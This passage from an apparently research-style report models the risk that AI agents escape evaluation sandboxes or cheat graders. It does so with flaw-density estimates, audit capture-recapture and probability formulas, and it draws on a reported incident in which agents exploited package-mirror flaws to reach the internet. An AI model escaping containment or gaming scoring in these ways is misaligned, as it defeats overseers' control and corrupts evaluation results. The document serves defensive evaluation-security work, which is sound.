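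An attacker would try stranger requests than these workloads made, so 91,000 lines is the low value. The middle and high values come from kernel-reduction experiments by Kurmus and colleagues, who found roughly 500,000 reachable lines in a kernel stripped of unneeded features and 2.4 million in a standard one.

| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2, all files | 43.2 million |
| QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines | Nearly 2 million |
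| KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| gVisor | About 200,000 |
| Firecracker | 50,000 to 85,000 |
| Container runtime | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Agent runner and logging service | 30,000 (assumed) |

*Firecracker vs QEMU* (Bunea, 2026) gives the QEMU figure and the lower one for Firecracker, and Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* gives the KVM figure. Both publishers are vendors with an interest in small virtual machines. A team that uses an open framework such as AISI's Inspect can count the runner's lines instead of assuming a figure.

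### Containment flaws

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable kernel code, thousands of lines | 91 | 500 | 2,400 |
| Kernel flaws per thousand lines | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| Share of those an agent could exploit | 6% | 20% | 100% |
| Container runtime, thousands of lines | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of the runtime an agent can reach | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Flaws in the package mirror | 5 | 20 | 80 |
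| Share of those an agent can reach | 19% | 40% | 65% |
| Share of reachable mirror flaws that open a way out | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Runner and logging service, thousands of lines | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Flaws per thousand lines of that code | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share of those an agent can reach | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of reachable ones that open a way out | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Settings that leave a way out | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 |

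The low and middle kernel densities are close to the lowest and highest that Alhazmi and colleagues found for Windows. The high density comes from the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. The low and middle values for the share of flaws an agent could exploit are close to the shares of GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's exploits that survived standard defences in ExploitGym. The high value is 100% because OpenAI's agents built a working exploit for all 948 flaws.

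The container runtime has the same flaw density as the kernel, and every flaw the agent can reach in it counts as a way out. The agent can reach only a small share of it because a runtime such as runc sets up a container and then hands it over to other software, as Miemietz, Reusch and colleagues (2025) explain in *MettEagle*.

The mirror's values are guesses informed by the 43 Artifactory flaws that JFrog disclosed in the summer of 2026. The 14% is the share of those flaws that made Artifactory send requests to unintended places. The middle value for settings comes from SandboxEscapeBench, whose specialist builders accidentally left four escape routes across 18 containers.

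Multiplying the inputs for each component gives the expected number of ways out.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.01 | 1.0 | 58 |
| Container runtime | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Package mirror | 0.05 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Runner and logging service | 0.005 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Settings | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Total | 0.12 | 2.6 | 76 |

The full range is about 600-fold, which is too wide to guide many decisions. It is also somewhat exaggerated, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. Suppose each kernel input has a 90% chance of lying within its range, and errors in the three inputs are independent and lognormal. The 90% range for the number of ways out through the kernel is then about 145-fold, compared with more than 5,000-fold from multiplying the extremes.

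Published escapes provide a rough check on the middle estimate of 1.1 flaws for the kernel and runtime. As with unpatched flaws, the number present at any time is a steady yearly rate multiplied by how long each flaw lasts. *Your Container Is Not a Sandbox* counts eight published container escapes in 18 months, or 5.3 a year. Vulnerabilities lasted an average of four years in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. If container escapes last as long, the code contains about 21 of them at any time. Many of these probably involve components or settings that this harness lacks. But even if only a fifth apply, the harness has about four, so the estimate of 1.1 may well be too low.

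### Two audits that overlap and a third that finds nothing

Suppose two teams separately audit everything except the kernel and the container runtime, which are too large for them. Each team finds 18 scoring flaws and two ways out. Nine of the scoring flaws and one of the ways out are on both lists. The evaluators repair all 27 distinct scoring flaws and three distinct ways out.

Capture-recapture gives estimates of 36 scoring flaws and four escape routes. Multiplying these by 1 + c² corrects for some flaws being harder to find than others. Two audits are not enough to estimate c, so the table uses three values. The highest comes from the earlier example of 40 easy and 160 hard flaws.

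| | c² = 0 | c² = 0.5 | c² = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated scoring flaws before repairs | 36 | 54 | 104 |
| Scoring flaws left | 9 | 27 | 77 |
| Estimated ways out before repairs | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Ways out left | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that a third audit finds a given remaining flaw | 50% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Ways out left if it finds none | 0.5 | 2.4 | 8 |

A third team of the same skill searches the repaired harness and finds nothing. Its chance of finding any particular remaining flaw is lower than the first two teams' average, because they have already removed most of the flaws that were easy to find. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that the chances of finding different flaws follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

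The third team had about a 50% chance of finding no way out whichever value of c² is right, so its failure doesn't help to choose between the values. It lowers the middle estimate only from 3 to 2.4.

The third team would have had only about a 0.2% chance of finding no scoring flaws under any of the three values. The evaluators should suspect the audit before concluding that the graders are free of flaws. The team may have had less time than the others or spent it on the sandbox. The repairs may also have removed related flaws that nobody had listed. Until the evaluators know which explanation is right, they should keep the estimate of 27 remaining scoring flaws.

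For the mirror, the runner, the logging service and the settings, the code-based range was 0.1 to 17 ways out. The two audits narrowed it to 0.5 to 8, from a 160-fold range to a 16-fold one. The middle estimate rose from 1.5 to 2.4, even though the evaluators had repaired three ways out, because the teams found more than the first estimate implied. These figures are fragile because the estimate for ways out rests on a single flaw that both teams found. They also exclude anything that all three teams were bound to miss.

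The audits don't cover the kernel or the container runtime, so the earlier estimates for those two still apply. Adding them gives totals of 0.5, 3.5 and 67 ways out.

### The chance that an agent finds a way out

At OpenAI, tens of thousands of agents used at least four new flaws in Artifactory, or roughly one per several thousand agents, though we don't know how many agents were looking for one. A reasonable range for a strong agent's chance of finding a given way out during one task is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 in the middle. This estimate uses a tenth of that chance for the weaker agent, because Claude Opus 4.6 built about a tenth as many exploits as Claude Mythos Preview in ExploitGym.

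If the number of ways out varies randomly around an average P, and each of m agents has a chance λ of finding any one of them, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is

1 − exp(−P × (1 − e^(−mλ)))

| Agents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weaker agent | 0.00005% | 0.004% | 0.7% |
| One stronger agent | 0.0005% | 0.035% | 6.5% |
| A thousand stronger agents | 0.5% | 28% | Nearly 100% |

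Ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks would take a thousand agents, so a thousand is not many for this harness. The example leaves out paths that need several flaws, so 28% is probably too low for agents that share what they find.

Cheating is much more likely than escape. With about 27 scoring flaws left, a strong agent that tried to cheat on all 100 tasks would almost certainly succeed on some. The number of tasks affected is therefore a more useful figure for scoring than the chance of at least one success.

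### A separate grader and small virtual machines

The evaluators could instead have started with a better design, in which the grader runs outside the agent's container and each agent has its own small virtual machine.

Separating the grader had very different effects on the three sets of tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested. After separation alone, Claude Opus 5 could still cheat without the grader's code on 76.8% of SETA tasks but only 7.5% of KernelBench tasks, with Terminal-Bench in between. The figures below adjust the starting estimate by applying these three reductions to the tasks' own flaws and the reductions for published exploits to the shared flaws.

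| Expected tasks an agent could cheat on | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader in the agent's container | 57 | 84 | 98 |
| Grader separated | 7 | 30 | 71 |

The estimate uses the success rate of published exploits as a rough substitute for the chance that a shared flaw survives. It also assumes that the agent can't read the grader's code.

The benefit of a virtual machine over a container depends on what one counts. Unikraft compares the 250,000 lines of code in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with 40 million lines for a container and its kernel, a 160-fold difference. Anjali and colleagues found that Firecracker allowed 36 of about 350 system calls to the host's kernel, while containers allowed all but 44, more than eight times as many. Yet the same workloads executed only 15% fewer lines of the host's kernel under Firecracker than in containers (77,392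 compared with 90,595), and they executed slightly more under gVisor than in containers.

None of these figures is a count of flaws. An agent in a virtual machine has much less control over the host code that runs on its behalf, so the 15% figure understates the benefit. The 160-fold figure overstates it, because an agent in a container can't reach most of the 40 million lines.

In this example, the low, middle and high estimates for the code protecting the host are 50,000, 250,000 and 335,000 lines. With the kernel's densities and exploitable shares, they give 0.006, 0.5 and 8 ways out, compared with 0.02, 1.1 and 59 for the container and its kernel. Even the middle estimate of 0.5 may be too high, because according to the forum post *Dirty Frag*, Google offers $250,000 for an escape from a KVM virtual machine to its host, and researchers have publicly demonstrated only one.

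The change makes little difference to the middle result. The expected number of ways out of the harness falls from 3.5 to 2.9, and the chance that the thousand agents find one falls from 28% to 24%. Most of the remaining ways out go through the package mirror, which the virtual machine does not protect. Keeping the containers and installing all packages in advance, so that agents need no mirror, would lower the chance to about 15%. Doing both would lower it to about 10%. The virtual machine matters much more if the kernel has as many flaws as in the high estimate, because it would remove about 50 of the 67 ways out.

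### Which inputs dominate

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values, for a thousand strong agents in the original design.

| Input | Range | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| A strong agent's chance of finding a given way out | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3% to 89% |
| Unevenness of flaws, c² | 0 to 1.9 | 14% to 58% |
| Share of kernel flaws an agent could exploit | 6% to 100% | 23% to 51% |
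| Reachable kernel code | 91,000 to 2.4 million lines | 23% to 50% |
| Kernel flaws per thousand lines | 0.002 to 0.024 | 23% to 37% |

The estimate depends most on the agent's chance of finding a given way out, which also has the weakest evidence behind it. Halving the number of agents has the same effect as halving that chance, because the formula depends only on their product. An evaluator who cuts the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 reduces the chance of an escape from 28% to 3% without changing the software.

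Precise line counts help little by comparison. Doubling the assumed size of the container runtime adds less than one percentage point. The sizes of the runner and the logging service no longer matter once the audits replace the estimates that depended on them. The most useful next measurement would be how often strong agents find a flaw that evaluators have deliberately left in a copy of the harness.

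### The same method before July 2026

Suppose someone at OpenAI had estimated the risk from Artifactory at the start of July 2026. By then, JFrog had published 20 Artifactory vulnerabilities since December 2021, or about 4.4 a year. If each lasted four years, the code still contained about 18 more. Four of the 20 let an anonymous or ordinary user gain extra privileges or run code on the server. Applying that share to the 18 gives about 3.5 serious flaws, and a 97% chance of at least one.

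The slower pace of the last two years would have suggested a less worrying estimate of about two undiscovered flaws and a 34% chance of a serious one. Artifactory had at least 43 flaws, so even the estimate of 18 was far too low.

It was harder to estimate in early July whether agents would find a flaw, because nobody had measured a discovery rate for a sandbox like this. With 20,000 agents and an expected 3.5 serious flaws, the chance that at least one agent finds a flaw is 7% if each agent has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of finding any given flaw. It is 47% if that chance is 1 in 100,000, and 95% if it is 1 in 10,000. The calculation would have justified treating the mirror as something agents might well break, but nobody could have used it to predict an escape that week.

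This test favors the method, because it uses a calculation chosen after the incident. Many other widely used services have a similar record, and the method would also have flagged those that agents never attacked. The method did somewhat better on scoring. The audits by Wang and colleagues, published in May, already implied about an 80% chance of a flaw affecting nearly every task. ExploitGym had such a flaw, but a single correct forecast at 80% is weak evidence for the method.

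OpenAI also had much better evidence than any calculation based on lines of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in May, around the time of the first escape. That access showed there was at least one way out.

By the end of June, agents had used at least two different Artifactory flaws. With two discoveries and no repeats, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next independent discovery will be a new flaw is 100%. Two discoveries are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they didn't suggest that agents were running out of new flaws to find. Anyone who had put the May and June findings together would have had good reason to delay restarting the tests until someone had searched the rebuilt mirror for flaws.

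### Threat modelling, red-team trials and safety cases

Threat modelling means listing what a system must protect, who might attack it and how. For the invented harness, this would include checking whether one agent can write anything that another can read. That check could have exposed OpenAI's message board. The 30-question checklist by Wang and colleagues helps find scoring flaws in a similar way.

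A threat model gives no probabilities, and it can only include attackers that somebody has imagined. OpenAI says its network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. After the incident, it advised organisations to stop assuming that attackers work one step at a time or need continuous human direction. A count based on flaw densities has less of this problem because it includes flaws that nobody has imagined, but it needs a threat model to supply the shares of flaws that are reachable and the list of risky settings.

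A red-team trial, in which people or agents try to break the system, measures the chance of an escape directly, including escapes that need several flaws, so nobody has to know how many flaws there are. But it can take many attempts. In the middle case, one strong agent has a 0.035% chance of escaping. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than this would take about 8,600 attempts without an escape. Fewer may be enough if agents are told to escape, because they will search harder than agents with another task, but evaluators would have to know how much harder.

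A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With 3.5 expected ways out, the chance that the harness has none is about 3%, so its safety case can't depend on the sandbox being free of flaws. A more promising safety case would rest on the claim that an agent that takes over the mirror still can't contact the internet. OpenAI's new design follows this approach. Evaluators can test such a claim with little effort by giving an agent control of the mirror at the start and seeing how far it gets.
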